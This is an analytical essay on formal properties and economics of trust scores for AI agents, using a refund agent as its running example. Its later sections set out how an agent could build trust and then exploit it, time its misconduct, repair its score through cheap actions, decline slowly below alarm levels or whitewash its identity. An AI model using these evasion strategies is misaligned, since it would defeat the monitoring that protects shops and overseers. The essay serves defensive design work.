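In *Formal Analysis of Models for the Dynamics of Trust Based on Experiences*, Jonker and Treur (1999) treated an update rule as a function that turns a sequence of experiences into a level of trust, and listed properties that such functions may have. One is that a good experience never lowers trust. A scheme that gives newcomers 0.5 and everyone else the Wilson lower bound lacks this property, since an agent's first success lowers its score from 0.5 to 0.21.

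Another property to check is monotonicity, which requires that if one agent's experiences are at least as good as another's at every step, it ends up with at least as much trust. AGENTCAP's rule is monotone because a higher old score always gives a higher new score, and a normal outcome never gives a lower score than an anomaly would. TRAP is not monotone because it misses slow declines. An agent whose readiness falls to 0.26 in small steps can keep its level, while one whose readiness drops suddenly to 0.27 loses two levels.

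Researchers have also tested such properties on data. *Human Experiments in Trust Dynamics* (Jonker, Schalken and colleagues, 2004) compared the properties with how 238 people responded to good and bad experiences. *Formal Analysis of Trust Dynamics in Human and Software Agent Experiments* (Bosse, Jonker, Treur and colleagues, 2007) used a program to check them against records of human and simulated behaviour. A shop could run the same kind of check on its refund log, even if the supplier kept the scoring formula secret. The log can reveal a violation, but finding none does not prove that the rule is sound.

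### Permissions that depend on history

A score discards most of the history behind it. In *A logical framework for history-based access control and reputation systems*, Krukow, Nielsen and Sassone (2008) let the gate test the history itself, using temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. F⁻¹(x) means that x was true at some time up to now, and G⁻¹(x) means that x was true at all times up to now. An earlier manuscript, *A Logical Framework for Reputation Systems* (2006), contains this rule for deciding whether to bid in an eBay seller's auction:

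¬F⁻¹(time-out) ∧ G⁻¹(negative → ignore)

The symbols ¬, ∧ and → stand for "not", "and" and "if … then". A time-out means that the buyer paid and heard nothing back, and "ignore" means that the buyer won but never paid. The buyer therefore bids only if the seller has never let a payment time out, and has left negative feedback only when the buyer failed to pay. For the refund agent, a rule of the same shape would be:

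¬F⁻¹(wrong payment) ∧ G⁻¹(complaint → refused)

The shop raises the limit only if the agent has never paid a claim it should have refused and every complaint came from a customer whose claim it refused. The rule ignores these complaints because they are expected, like bad feedback from a seller who was not paid. A score of 0.976 is not enough to apply this rule, because it does not show whether the one failure was a wrong payment or a late one.

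In this framework, a history is a list of sessions, each containing a set of events, and new events can be added to old sessions. When the clerk inspects the lamp after eleven days, the verdict goes into that refund's session, and the system re-evaluates the rule from that point on. The designer also declares which events exclude each other, such as paying and refusing the same claim, and which depend on others. For example, a payment can be wrong only if the agent made it.

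Checking such a rule takes little computation. To track F⁻¹(wrong payment), the system needs only one stored value, which becomes true when a session contains a wrong payment and then stays true. Krukow and colleagues prove that a similar shortcut works for every formula in their basic language. The system can summarise the sessions before the oldest incomplete one, and keeps full details only from that one onwards. With 50 refunds a day and verdicts after eleven days, it would keep about 550 sessions in full. A late verdict on the oldest would require the system to recalculate only several thousand true-or-false values.

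However, after one wrong payment, or one that the clerk marks as wrong by mistake, the first half of the rule stays false until somebody corrects the record. Krukow and colleagues describe extensions that count events, which would let the shop tolerate, say, two wrong payments.

### Five properties worth checking

| Property | Precise form |
|---|---|
| Range | In every state the system can reach, 0 ≤ score ≤ 1 |
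| No unearned rise | If no new evidence about the agent arrives between two times, its score at the later time is no higher than at the earlier one |
| Approved promotion | promotion → X⁻¹(¬promotion S approval) |
| Prompt restriction | If a serious violation enters the record at time t, the refund limit is back at $50 no later than t + 1 hour |
| Possible recovery | From every state in which a wrong label has reduced the agent's permission, some sequence of possible events restores it |

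In the formula for approved promotion, X⁻¹ means "at the previous step" and S means "since". The formula requires an approval before each promotion, with no other promotion in between. The simpler formula promotion → F⁻¹(approval), which requires only an approval at some point in the past, would be a mistake because a manager's single approval in January would cover every later promotion.

The range property is easy to prove for AGENTCAP because its two formulas only move the score part of the way towards 1 or 0. Microsoft's calibration guide gives the compliance component a range of 0 to 1000 and deducts 50 points per violation, but doesn't state that deductions stop at 0. On a literal reading, 21 violations would take the component from 1000 to −50.

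Microsoft's behaviour component also lets an agent gain points it has not earned, because it "resets to 500 after 30 days with no anomalies". An agent whose behaviour score has fallen to 0 can stay switched off for a month and gain 500 points on that component, which adds 125 to its total score. Read literally, the rule would also cut a perfect 1000 to 500 after a clean month, which Microsoft almost certainly did not intend.

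Progressive Trust has the approved-promotion property only if a promotion means raising an agent's ceiling. Sato always requires human approval for that, but policies may also allow more actions below the ceiling as the agent's scores rise, without a new credential. If any action the gate newly allows counts as a promotion, the property fails. Either design may be acceptable, but a manager should know which one the shop is using.

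Sato's draft does not ensure prompt restriction, because the most serious reductions wait for a human, with no deadline. A scheme from the telecoms company Ericsson also fails to ensure it, although the designers proved the scheme safe. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes scoring the tools that AI agents use to run mobile networks. Each tool starts in a Learning state and can become Trusted. If it misbehaves, it moves through Monitored and Restricted to Revoked. Sharma and colleagues prove that a Trusted tool needs at least three steps to reach Revoked, which takes at least 28 hours under the default waiting times.

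They count this as a safety property because it gives operators time to intervene. But a tool loses the right to change the network only when it becomes Restricted, and it must first spend 24 hours as Monitored. Even if one event takes its score from 80 to 20, it can keep making changes for a day unless an operator overrides the wait by changing the thresholds. A refund agent caught paying strangers could issue about 50 more refunds in that time. The proof is valid, but a shop would want such an agent restricted immediately.

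Possible recovery, unlike the other four, requires only that a way back exists, not that every agent takes it. AGENTCAP seems to lack it, because an isolated agent can no longer produce the normal outcomes that would raise its score. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe no release from isolation, so if a wrong label caused it, somebody would have to reset the agent by hand.

### Two errors found by reading

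Version 03 of Sato's draft contains two rules for idle agents that no program can always follow together. Under clause (a) of section 6.2, a score must not increase without new signals, but under clause (e), a score below the baseline rises towards it over time. Suppose the refund agent's effectiveness is 0.3, the baseline is 0.5 and the agent sits idle for 30 days, the default half-life for that measurement. Clause (e) requires the score to have risen, which clause (a) prohibits.

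Deleting clause (e) would not be enough, because clause (c) conflicts with clause (a). Clause (c) requires the gap between the score and the baseline to shrink by at least half in each half-life. The gap here is 0.2, so after 30 days the score must be at least 0.4, which clause (a) rules out. The conflict affects every score below the baseline and none above it. Sato's worked example of a 45-day absence doesn't reveal it because the example uses only scores above 0.5.

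The error in Microsoft's guide is in this formula for idle agents:

daily_decay = max(0, (days_since_last_activity − 7) × 2)

Going by its name, this is the number of points to remove each day. An agent would lose 2 points on day 8, 4 on day 9, and so on up to 46 on day 30, for a total of 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 23), or 552 points. The accompanying text, however, describes a loss of 2 points a day between days 7 and 30, with a maximum of 46. The formula and the text agree if the formula gives the total loss so far, so the most likely mistake is the word "daily".

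A limit on decay should contain the damage, but the guide is inconsistent about that too. It does not let a score decay below the floor of the agent's current tier, and gives 700 as the floor for a Verified Partner. In the guide's own table, that tier starts at 900. It is also unclear whether the floor moves down when an agent drops into a lower tier. For an agent that starts at 950 and sits idle for 30 days, the possible readings give very different results:

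| How the system reads the guide | Score on day 30 | Most demanding action allowed in a general business |
|---|---|---|
| The formula gives the total loss | 904 | Administer the system |
| Daily loss, floor at 900 | 900 | Administer the system |
| Daily loss, floor fixed at 700 | 700 | Put software into service |
| Daily loss, floor falls with the tier | 398 | Read data |

So a programmer who copies the formula would build a different system from one who follows the sentence below it. A single test would expose the difference by leaving an agent idle for 30 days and comparing its loss with 46.

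### How a model checker would find the first error

A model checker is a program that works out every state a system can reach and tests a property in each. If the property fails, the checker prints the steps that led there, called a counterexample. Well-known tools include SPIN and the checker for TLA+, a language for specifying systems. Sato's idle rules need only a tiny model:

- The score is a multiple of 0.1 between 0 and 1, and starts at 0.5.
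- A good event adds 0.1 and a bad event subtracts 0.2, without leaving that range.
- A wait of one half-life halves the gap between the score and 0.5, rounding towards 0.5 where necessary.

The sizes of the steps are invented, since the draft does not specify them. The property to test is clause (a): a wait never raises the score. From 0.5, the checker tries all three events and reaches 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, with no violation. It then tries all three from each new score, and soon finds this:

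| Step | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 0.5 |
| 1 | Bad event | 0.3 |
| 2 | Wait of one half-life | 0.4 |

If the designer puts contradictory rules into the model, a check can pass when it should fail. Suppose clauses (a) and (c) are both rules that every wait must obey. No new score satisfies both when the current score is 0.3, so an agent at 0.3 can never wait in the model. The checker would then report that waiting never raises the score, but only because the model leaves out this case. The designer could find the contradiction by also checking that waiting is possible in every state.

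One repair is to drop clause (e) and apply the halving only to scores above the baseline. A low score then stays the same until new evidence arrives, and clause (a) holds for all eleven scores. But if the gate also stops agents with scores below 0.4 from acting, an agent that falls to 0.3 because of one mistaken bad mark can no longer do anything to earn a good mark, so its score stays at 0.3. Clause (e) would have let that agent recover, but it would have done the same for agents that deserved their low scores. A better solution is to add an event in which a human corrects the label and the system recalculates the score, or to let the agent keep drafting decisions for a clerk to approve.

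Exhaustive checking also catches errors in proofs written by hand. Sharma and colleagues state that after an operator changes the thresholds, their algorithm leaves every tool in the state that matches its score. With their default thresholds, a score of 75 matches Monitored, but the algorithm demotes a Trusted tool only below 70, so a Trusted tool at 75 stays Trusted. A Restricted tool at 60 should become Monitored, but no line of the algorithm moves it. These three states and the whole-number scores from 0 to 100 give only 303 combinations to check, and 30 of them contradict the claim even with automatic recovery switched on. The gap between the scores for gaining and losing Trusted status is probably deliberate, to stop tools switching back and forth. If so, the claim needs correcting more than that part of the algorithm does.

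### What researchers have checked by machine

AGENTCAP includes a static analyser, which examines a policy without running the agent. It works out which permissions an agent may hold together and whether the agent can ever collect all those it needs for a task. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the analyser classified all 28 pairs and found that six were forbidden. None of the allowed combinations would have let an agent both read sensitive data and send it outside.

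The analyser also found that no agent could ever obtain permission to delete a customer, because the rules on prerequisites conflicted with the rules on forbidden combinations. The refund desk would have the same problem if one rule required an agent to have permission to read orders before it could get permission to pay refunds, and another rule stopped it from holding both permissions. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao corrected a similar conflict in their banking policy. The analyser then classified all 55 pairs of that policy's 11 permissions and confirmed that agents could complete all six declared tasks.

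The checks Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report cover combinations of permissions, not how the trust score changes over time, so they would miss the spiral of refusals that can leave an agent with no permissions. They also cite Doshi and colleagues (2026), who used the tool Alloy to analyse rules for how agents call tools. Alloy searches for counterexamples only up to a chosen size, so finding none does not rule out errors in larger cases.

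Other researchers have used Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the last. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) covers systems that check an agent's authority when an action takes effect. It proves that an agent cannot reuse a single-use approval, which is similar to what the approved-promotion property requires. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for agent permissions. Some of its proofs cover the checking functions in the deployed code, and others cover separate models of that code.

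*PerMIT* (2026), on protecting an agent's long-term memory from tampering, comes closer to reputation because it includes a protocol for sharing trust across a community. But its Lean proofs cover only the single-user version, and the shared protocol and its probability bounds have at most pen-and-paper proofs. Nobody appears to have verified the update rule of an AI agent's trust score in TLA+, SPIN or Lean, even though AGENTCAP's two formulas or Sato's idle rules would take little work to verify in any of them.

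"Formally verified" can also mislead when it is the name for a range of scores. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) rates skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent, and calls its top level "formally verified". The level's description requires a skill to pass a formal analysis, but its definition includes any skill with a score of at least 0.75. Because the score can decay, a skill could also lose the label even though its code and any proof about it had not changed.

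### What a proof leaves open

A proof about a trust specification applies to a model of the system, not to the program that runs. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) makes this distinction for proofs checked with the proof assistant Lean. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, but applying the conclusion to a real system requires further assumptions that Lean does not check. The proofs in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, for instance, assume that whoever issues approvals is honest, and do not show that the approval service records them correctly.

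The most important assumption behind a trust score is that the labels are right. Suppose the shop proves that its system cuts the limit to $50 within an hour of a serious violation entering the record. If a clerk marks a fraudulent $900 payment as correct, no violation enters the record and the limit stays at $5,000, which the proof allows. AGENTCAP's guarantee also depends on the labels and the policy being right, and its designers state that their checks cannot make up for a source that somebody wrongly trusted.

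The program may also differ from the model. It might round scores, process two events at once or restart halfway through an update, none of which the eleven-score model includes. Testers can look for differences by feeding thousands of random event sequences to both and comparing the scores after every step. They can also check the properties while the program runs. Krukow and colleagues built a prototype that watches a Java program and stops it when it is about to break a rule written in their logic. The shop could put a similar monitor between the scoring program and the gate to block any promotion without a fresh approval and raise an alarm if a score goes up while the agent is idle. The monitor would need to be a separate program that reads the log itself, since one that relied on the scoring program's record of events could repeat its mistakes.

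## Agents that earn trust in order to misuse it

A monitor of this kind can confirm that a score follows its rules, but it can't show why the agent has behaved well. Most agents with a good record have one because they are reliable. Others may have one because somebody wants the access it brings, such as a fraudster who controls the refund agent or a supplier with its own plan. An agent whose choices respond to future rewards could also build a good record to gain that access itself. How an agent behaves under observation may not predict how it behaves elsewhere. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, using models in which one party must decide how far to trust another whose motives are hidden.

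### Honest until the stakes are high

The standard model comes from *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985). A decision-maker relies on an adviser over a limited number of rounds. In each round the adviser privately learns a fact that the decision-maker needs and sends a message about it. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains when the decision-maker gets things wrong. Some rounds matter more than others, and after each one the decision-maker finds out whether the message was true.

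A single lie exposes an enemy, and the decision-maker then stops listening. The enemy therefore weighs the gain from lying now against the value of being believed later. While little is at stake, the enemy tells the truth, and each true message increases the decision-maker's trust. The enemy lies when a round is important enough. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) find the same sequence in later work on reputation, where a party typically builds trust early and then destroys it by exploiting it.

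A fraudster who controls the refund agent would not steal $50 today if doing so ruined the chance to steal $5,000 next month. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, described the same choice for governments that hold a cracked code or a double agent. Using such a resource risks revealing it, so it may be better to save it for a more important event. We should therefore expect a long period without misuse from a patient attacker as well as from a trustworthy agent.

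An agent that behaves honestly only to earn trust still does useful work in the meantime. If each correct refund saves a shop $10 of a clerk's time, 500 of them cover the loss from one $5,000 theft. The shop comes out ahead if the agent handles more than 500 refunds correctly before stealing, and loses money if its limit rises early enough for it to steal sooner.

### When good conduct pays

The same comparison gives a formula for the largest gain that a threat of exclusion can deter. Let v be the benefit of keeping access for one period, and let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that the party in control gives to a benefit one period later. A δ of 0.99 means that a dollar next period counts as 99 cents today. Suppose that one act of misconduct brings a gain of G and costs the agent its access for the next n periods. The loss is

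vδ + vδ² + … + vδⁿ = vδ(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ)

Good conduct pays if this sum is at least G. For δ = 0.99, and a supplier that earns $10 per period from the agent's access, the limits are:

| Length of exclusion | Largest gain deterred | With v = $10 | If the shop detects one theft in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 periods | 9.5v | $95 | $24 |
| 41 periods | 33v | $334 | $84 |
| 79 periods | 54v | $542 | $136 |
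| Permanent | 99v | $990 | $248 |

The last column multiplies the expected loss by the chance of detection. Even permanent exclusion with certain detection falls far short of deterring a $5,000 theft. At $10 per period, deterrence would require a δ of at least 0.998.

The value of δ depends on the chance that the shop will replace the agent anyway, as well as on the supplier's patience. If that chance is 1 per cent in each period, the future counts for at least 1 per cent less per period, however patient the supplier is. If the shop announces a replacement date, then with ten periods left, permanent exclusion costs the supplier no more than exclusion for ten periods, so the limit drops from 99v to 9.5v. A shop that plans to switch suppliers should lower the old agent's refund limit before it gives notice.

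Late detection also weakens the threat of permanent exclusion, because the agent can keep stealing until its first theft is discovered. If a period is a day and the warehouse takes eleven days to discover a wrong refund, the agent could steal once a day, eleven times in all. Discounting over those eleven days has a smaller effect, reducing the value of permanent exclusion only from 99v to 89v.

The formula also gives the shop a second way to set the refund limit. The earlier break-even calculation worked out how often a reliable agent could make a mistake at each size of claim. The shop can now also work out how much a dishonest agent could take in a single claim before the threat of exclusion stops deterring it. With 41 periods of exclusion and one theft in four detected, that limit is $84, and good conduct does not raise it. For larger claims, the shop needs some other protection or a supplier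 with more to lose.

### Why a reputation wears out

In Sobel's model the decision-maker always discovers a lie, but the shop often cannot tell a dishonest refund from an honest mistake. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) asked what happens to a reputation over the long run when others see only noisy signals of conduct.

Their example can be read as a story about a seller who deals with a series of new customers. The seller can work hard or cut corners, and each customer can buy the premium service or the basic one. A customer who buys premium gets 3 if the seller works hard and 0 if not, while the seller gets 2 for working hard and 3 for cutting corners. If the customer buys basic, the seller still gets more by cutting corners than by working hard. Customers see a public signal, such as a review, that is more often good when the seller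 works hard but can be good or bad after either choice. They also think the seller may be a committed type who always works hard.

An ordinary seller can profit from this belief for a long time by working hard. But Cripps and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of the game, customers eventually learn that the seller is the ordinary type. Once customers are nearly sure that the seller will work hard, one bad review hardly changes their minds, so the seller loses almost nothing from a small lapse. The seller therefore lapses now and then, and over many rounds the lapses form a pattern that reveals the seller's type. If customers could see the seller's choices directly, the first lapse would reveal it, and fear of that could sustain the reputation indefinitely.

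The theorem does not specify how long this takes, and it assumes that the seller's type never changes. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations depend on something that keeps renewing uncertainty about the seller's type, such as an occasional change of owner. Regularly replacing a supplier's model would have a similar effect.

The Beta score shares this argument's weak point, because each failure lowers the score less as the record grows. With 60 successes and no failures, the refund agent's score is 0.984, and it could make five wrong payments in a row without dropping below a threshold of 0.9. With 1,000 successes it could make 110, which would total $5,500 at $50 each or $550,000 at $5,000 each. A long record is good evidence that the agent has been reliable, but it also lets a dishonest party make more wrong payments before the score falls below the threshold.

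A trust score that drops old events keeps each new failure important, but it also erases old misconduct. *Limited Records and Reputation* (Liu and Skrzypacz; working paper, final version 2014) models a market in which newcomers see only what a long-lived player did in the last K periods. An opportunist who has cheated can therefore regain a clean record by behaving well for K periods.

In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, trust starts to return before the record is clean. Customers who can still see the old misconduct know they are dealing with an opportunist. They still trust the opportunist a little more each period, because an opportunist who cheats now loses the larger gain from cheating later, when the record looks clean. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble, and the customers who arrive last bear the loss.

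Several agent schemes have records of this kind. The AWS score covers an agent's last 50 actions, and the agent loses its Trusted tier when the score drops below 71. If the score were simply the success rate, an agent could fail 14 times in every 50 actions and stay Trusted. AWS's separate minimum for safety would prevent this only if the failures counted as safety failures.

The two results together suggest forgetting good events sooner than bad ones. If the shop counted only the last 100 successes but kept every failure for much longer, the agent with 1,000 successes could make ten wrong payments, instead of 110, before its score fell below 0.9. This would also hurt an honest agent whenever a clerk marked one of its correct refunds as wrong, because that mark would stay on its record longer.

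### How much misconduct a rule lets through

AGENTCAP addresses the misuse of earned trust by lowering the score much more for an anomaly than it raises it for a normal outcome. At a score of 0.8, a normal outcome adds 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, and an anomaly subtracts 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, so one anomaly cancels 120 normal outcomes. The score therefore holds steady on average if about 0.83 per cent of actions, or one in 121, are anomalous.

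An agent with this rate still loses a permission that requires 0.8 after every anomaly, because an anomaly takes even a perfect score of 1 down to 0.7. To regain the permission, an agent whose score was 1 before the anomaly needs 41 normal outcomes, and one whose score was exactly 0.8 needs 79. If the refund agent has one anomaly in every 121 actions, evenly spaced, its score swings between 0.62 and 0.89. It lacks the permission for 64 of the 121 actions, although its average score is about 0.78.

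These recovery times also show that the threat of exclusion is weakest for agents with the best records, which have the least to lose from one betrayal. If each normal outcome takes one period, an agent with a perfect score risks 41 periods of exclusion, worth 33v, while an agent that has only just qualified risks 79 periods, worth 54v. Multiplying the score by 0.5 instead of 0.7 would lengthen both exclusions, but it would also exclude honest agents for longer after a single mistake.

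The rate of 0.83 per cent covers only the misconduct the system labels. Anything it misses counts as a normal outcome and raises the score slightly. If the shop detects a quarter of wrong payments, an agent can make them in 3.3 per cent of its actions and its score will stay at 0.8.

### Alternating good and bad conduct

An agent that knows how its score is updated can time its misconduct. Under a moving average with a weight of 0.1, an agent can misbehave in one of every seven actions forever without its score falling below 0.8, because six good results are enough to make up for one bad one.

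The AGENTCAP rule is far stricter. An agent that misbehaved once could do so again after 79 normal outcomes, but it could not use the permission in between. How much this deters an agent depends on how long 79 normal outcomes take. If the policy still lets an agent with a score of 0.56 read account balances, and each successful reading counts as a normal outcome, the agent could regain the permission with 79 readings, which a program could make in a few minutes. The supplier would then lose a few minutes' income instead of 79 periods' income. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on fixed sets of attacks and left adaptive attackers for future work, so their results do not show how it would perform against an agent that repairs its score this way.

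The shop can close this loophole by counting only outcomes from work with similar stakes, or by also requiring a minimum number of days. This makes it harder for honest agents with one bad mark to regain trust, because they can no longer make payments and can earn comparable outcomes only by drafting refunds for a clerk to approve. At 50 claims a day, the clerk would have one or two days of extra work after every anomaly, whether or not the agent was at fault.

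It might seem that a dishonest agent would do best with long cycles, building up a high score and then running it down. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, tested this idea in a model of a seller of refurbished phones. The seller knows which phones are faulty and can either admit it or describe them as excellent. A public honesty score, calculated as a moving average, rises when the seller admits a fault and falls when somebody detects a lie. Undetected lies leave it unchanged. If the seller lies about a share u of the faulty phones, and buyers or inspectors detect a share γ of the lies, the score settles around

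(1 − u) / (1 − u + γu)

With γ = 0.3, a seller who lies about half the faulty phones gets a score of 0.77, although the seller's true rate of honesty is 0.5.

Long cycles bring no advantage when the score adjusts slowly. No strategy then earns more in the long run than holding the score at one well-chosen level with a steady mixture of truth and lies. Arcaklioglu and Eksin compare credibility to a stock. A cycle that builds it up and then uses it up returns to where it started, so the seller gains nothing from the cycle. In their simulations, however, long cycles were profitable when demand was seasonal, and swings between a high and a low score were profitable when every switch between honesty and lying had a fixed cost. A shop that looks only for bursts of bad conduct could therefore miss sellers who lie at a low, constant rate, which can be just as profitable.

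The model also measures how much the seller gains from undetected misconduct. In the main example, 30 per cent of the phones are good and γ is 0.3. The seller's best strategy sells a phone in 42 per cent of rounds if buyers take the score at face value, but in at most 30 per cent if they know the detection rate and correct the score for it. Sales are 41 per cent higher without the correction. When buyers do correct the score, the seller gains nothing by managing it and does best by always telling the truth or always lying.

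This points to a defence that is cheap to apply. The shop can estimate the detection rate from random inspections and work back from the score to the true rate of misconduct:

(1 − score) / (1 − (1 − γ) × score)

For a score of 0.77 and γ = 0.3, this gives 0.5 again. The formula fits scores that leave out undetected misconduct, as this one does. If the score counted undetected misconduct as success, the shop would need a slightly different formula. Both formulas magnify labelling errors. If the shop detects one wrong payment in four, each recorded one stands for about four, so a mistaken complaint against an honest agent would also count about four times.

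All this assumes that every round offers roughly the same gain. Nothing in the model corresponds to one exceptionally large opportunity.

### Small tasks first, then a large one

Raising an agent's refund limit in stages lets it gain the opportunity to misuse a high limit by being honest on small claims. But there are still good reasons to start small. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a relationship between a decision-maker who may have a hidden bias and an informant who can stop supplying information after a betrayal. If the possible bias is large, both do best when the stakes grow from round to round. A biased decision-maker then behaves well early on because the later rounds are worth waiting for.

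The stakes grow by a factor of 4b² per round, where b is the distance between the biased party's preferred decision and the other party's. Atakan and colleagues illustrate the model with b = 1, ten rounds and an initial 90 per cent chance that the decision-maker is biased. The stakes then quadruple each round, so the last round accounts for 75 per cent of the total and the first six together for 0.4 per cent.

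| Rounds | Share of total stakes | Chance of betrayal in each round, if there has been none so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.4% | 0 |
| 7 | 1.2% | 20% |
| 8 | 4.7% | 50% |
| 9 | 18.8% | 50% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 50% |

In the first six rounds, a biased party behaves exactly as an unbiased one would, so a rational observer who sees six clean rounds would still put the chance of bias at 90 per cent. But a Beta score rises from 0.5 to 0.875 over the same rounds. After the seventh clean round it reaches 0.89, although the chance of good conduct in the next round is only 0.5.

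The model is pessimistic by design, starting with nine biased parties for every unbiased one. Even so, its best arrangement uses rising stakes, because without them the biased party would have less reason to behave well at the start. Atakan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people chose to start small when they could set the stakes themselves. For the refund agent, small early limits screen out impatient thieves, who take $50 when they can, and reduce what the shop loses in the process, but they do not screen out patient thieves.

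One real case of patiently earning trust involved people rather than AI agents, as far as anyone knows. XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In 2021 a contributor under the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes to Lasse Collin, the volunteer who maintained it. In 2022 several other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, pressed Collin to share the work. By early 2023 Jia Tan could approve changes and publish releases.

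In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of XZ Utils containing a backdoor. It let anyone with a secret key run commands on affected servers through SSH, the usual program for logging in remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to XZ Utils and published the finding on 29 March. By then the two versions had reached test editions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux systems, but few systems in everyday use.

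Almost any formula would have given Jia Tan an excellent score in January 2024, after more than two years of accepted work. That work was mostly genuine, so labeling it more accurately would not have helped much. Checking the releases might have helped, because part of the malicious code was in the packages Jia Tan published but not in the public source code that others would expect to build them from. Comparing the two would have revealed the difference. But someone has to make such comparisons, and Collin, a volunteer, had shared access because he did not have enough time to maintain the project alone.

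The shop could likewise require a second approval for large claims, whatever the agent's record. At two such claims a day and $10 of a clerk's time for each, this would cost $7,300 a year, slightly less than the $7,500 a year the shop would lose if $5,000 were stolen three times in two years. If the shop expects fewer thefts than that, it could instead have a clerk approve a random share of large claims and cap the total the agent can pay out in a day. An honest agent's customers would then sometimes wait for their money.

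Another option is a deposit that the supplier forfeits after proven misconduct. With v at $10, exclusion for 41 periods deters gains of up to $334, so a deposit of about $4,700 would cover the rest of a $5,000 theft if detection were certain. If the shop detects only one theft in four, the deposit would have to be about $19,700. A large company might not mind, but a small, honest supplier might be unable to pay that much, and one wrong verdict could ruin the supplier.

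### Gradual decline

An agent can also misuse trust a little at a time. *Dynamic Deception* (Anderson and Smith, 2013), a theoretical study of players who profit from private information, describes how imperfect monitoring tempts such a player to gradually use up that advantage. The seller in Cripps and colleagues' model also does damage through small lapses, each too minor to matter alone.

Suppose the refund agent's wrong payments rise steadily from 1 per cent to 4 per cent over 30 weeks. At 350 refunds a week, the weekly number of wrong payments grows by about one every three weeks, which is far less than the normal variation from one week to the next. A rule that compares each reading only with the previous one will probably miss this rise, just as TRAP missed almost every slow decline in its simulations.

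The remedy is to compare recent conduct with a fixed standard. The shop might count wrong payments in each batch of 100 refunds and investigate if there are four or more. If the agent's true error rate has risen to 4 per cent, 57 per cent of batches will trigger an investigation. Since a batch takes two days, the shop would catch the problem in about four days on average. An agent that stays at 1 per cent would trigger a false alarm in 1.8 per cent of batches, or about once every 15 weeks.

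Those figures assume that the shop finds every wrong payment. If it finds only a quarter of them, it will take about 15 weeks to catch an agent whose true error rate is 4 per cent. A lower alarm level would catch the agent sooner but would also raise more false alarms for agents that have not changed. Spending money on inspections is therefore likely to help more than improving the formula when an agent declines slowly.

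Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, argue that malicious behaviour often develops gradually before it causes visible harm, so their system tries to detect it early. The system learns how agents normally act, predicts each agent's next action and compares the prediction with what the agent does. If the estimated risk exceeds 0.7, the system can bar the agent from upcoming tasks and start an investigation. Hu and colleagues note that a lower limit catches subtler changes but raises more false alarms, the same trade-off as with batches of refunds.

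They tested the system on teams of AI agents, all running Qwen3-8B, under six kinds of attack, including planted instructions, impersonation and collusion. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Their system's F1 was on average 15.0 per cent higher than that of R-Judge, which uses a language model to judge the agents' behaviour, and 16.6 per cent higher than that of AgentMonitor, a trained detector.

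The design also penalises dishonest agents by taking their deposit, lowering their reputation and excluding them from future teams. Hu and colleagues describe this part as a repeated game, but their experiments measured only detection and speed. They did not test whether the penalties made any agent more honest, or whether an agent that knew about them could build up a good reputation and then exploit it. The six attacks also did not include a slow decline designed to stay below the alarm level, so the improvement in F1 is evidence about recognisable attacks but provides little evidence about a patient agent.

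## New identities, copies and changed agents

A threat to exclude a dishonest agent works only if the shop can recognise the agent when it comes back. If the supplier can register the same program under a new name the next morning, the program is excluded for one night instead of 41 periods. The supplier can also keep the name but swap the model behind it, and the new model then starts with the record the old one earned.

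### What a record belongs to

"The refund agent" could mean the language model, which thousands of other companies may also use, or the configuration, which is that model together with the shop's prompt, tools and settings. It could also mean the account the program runs under, or the supplier that owns the program. If a badly worded prompt leads the agent to pay $900 to a stranger, the mistake will lower the trust score of whichever one the shop records it against.

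| The record belongs to | Who bears the consequences | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Every company that uses the model, however good its prompt | The model may not be at fault |
| The configuration | Whoever runs that exact combination | Editing one sentence of the prompt starts an empty record |
| The account | Whoever holds the account, until they open another | The program behind the account can change |
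| The owner | All of the owner's agents, good and bad | A good record from simple agents vouches for an untested one |

A track record attached to the agent's configuration is best for predicting how it will handle the next refund, because the configuration largely determines how the agent behaves. A record attached to the owner is best for incentives, because the owner loses income when the shop withdraws access and can act to prevent that. A shop that wants both needs two records, using the configuration's to set the refund limit and the owner's to decide whether to allow the owner any access.

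Current specifications mostly score the account. Sato calculates the five measurements for each agent identity. Hood provides identifiers for both the owner and the agent, and compares the scheme to credit bureaus, which attach evidence to numbers issued by national authorities. The score still describes the agent. In Microsoft's draft identity specification, each agent has a random identifier and must name a human sponsor who is responsible for it.

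If the shop runs ten identical refund agents at once, it can reasonably pool their results. A pooled record needs 35 flawless refunds to reach a Wilson bound of 0.9, whereas ten separate records would need 35 each, or 350 in all. But because the copies also share every weakness, a forged invoice that fools one will probably fool the others. A fraudster can send it to all ten on the same afternoon, so the daily cap on payments should apply to their combined total.

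### Why free names make newcomers suspect

Whitewashing means dropping a name with a bad record and starting again under a new one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed how this harms everyone else. In their model, a large group of players pair up at random in each period, and each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. A defector paired with a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each period, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Anyone can look up what each name has done.

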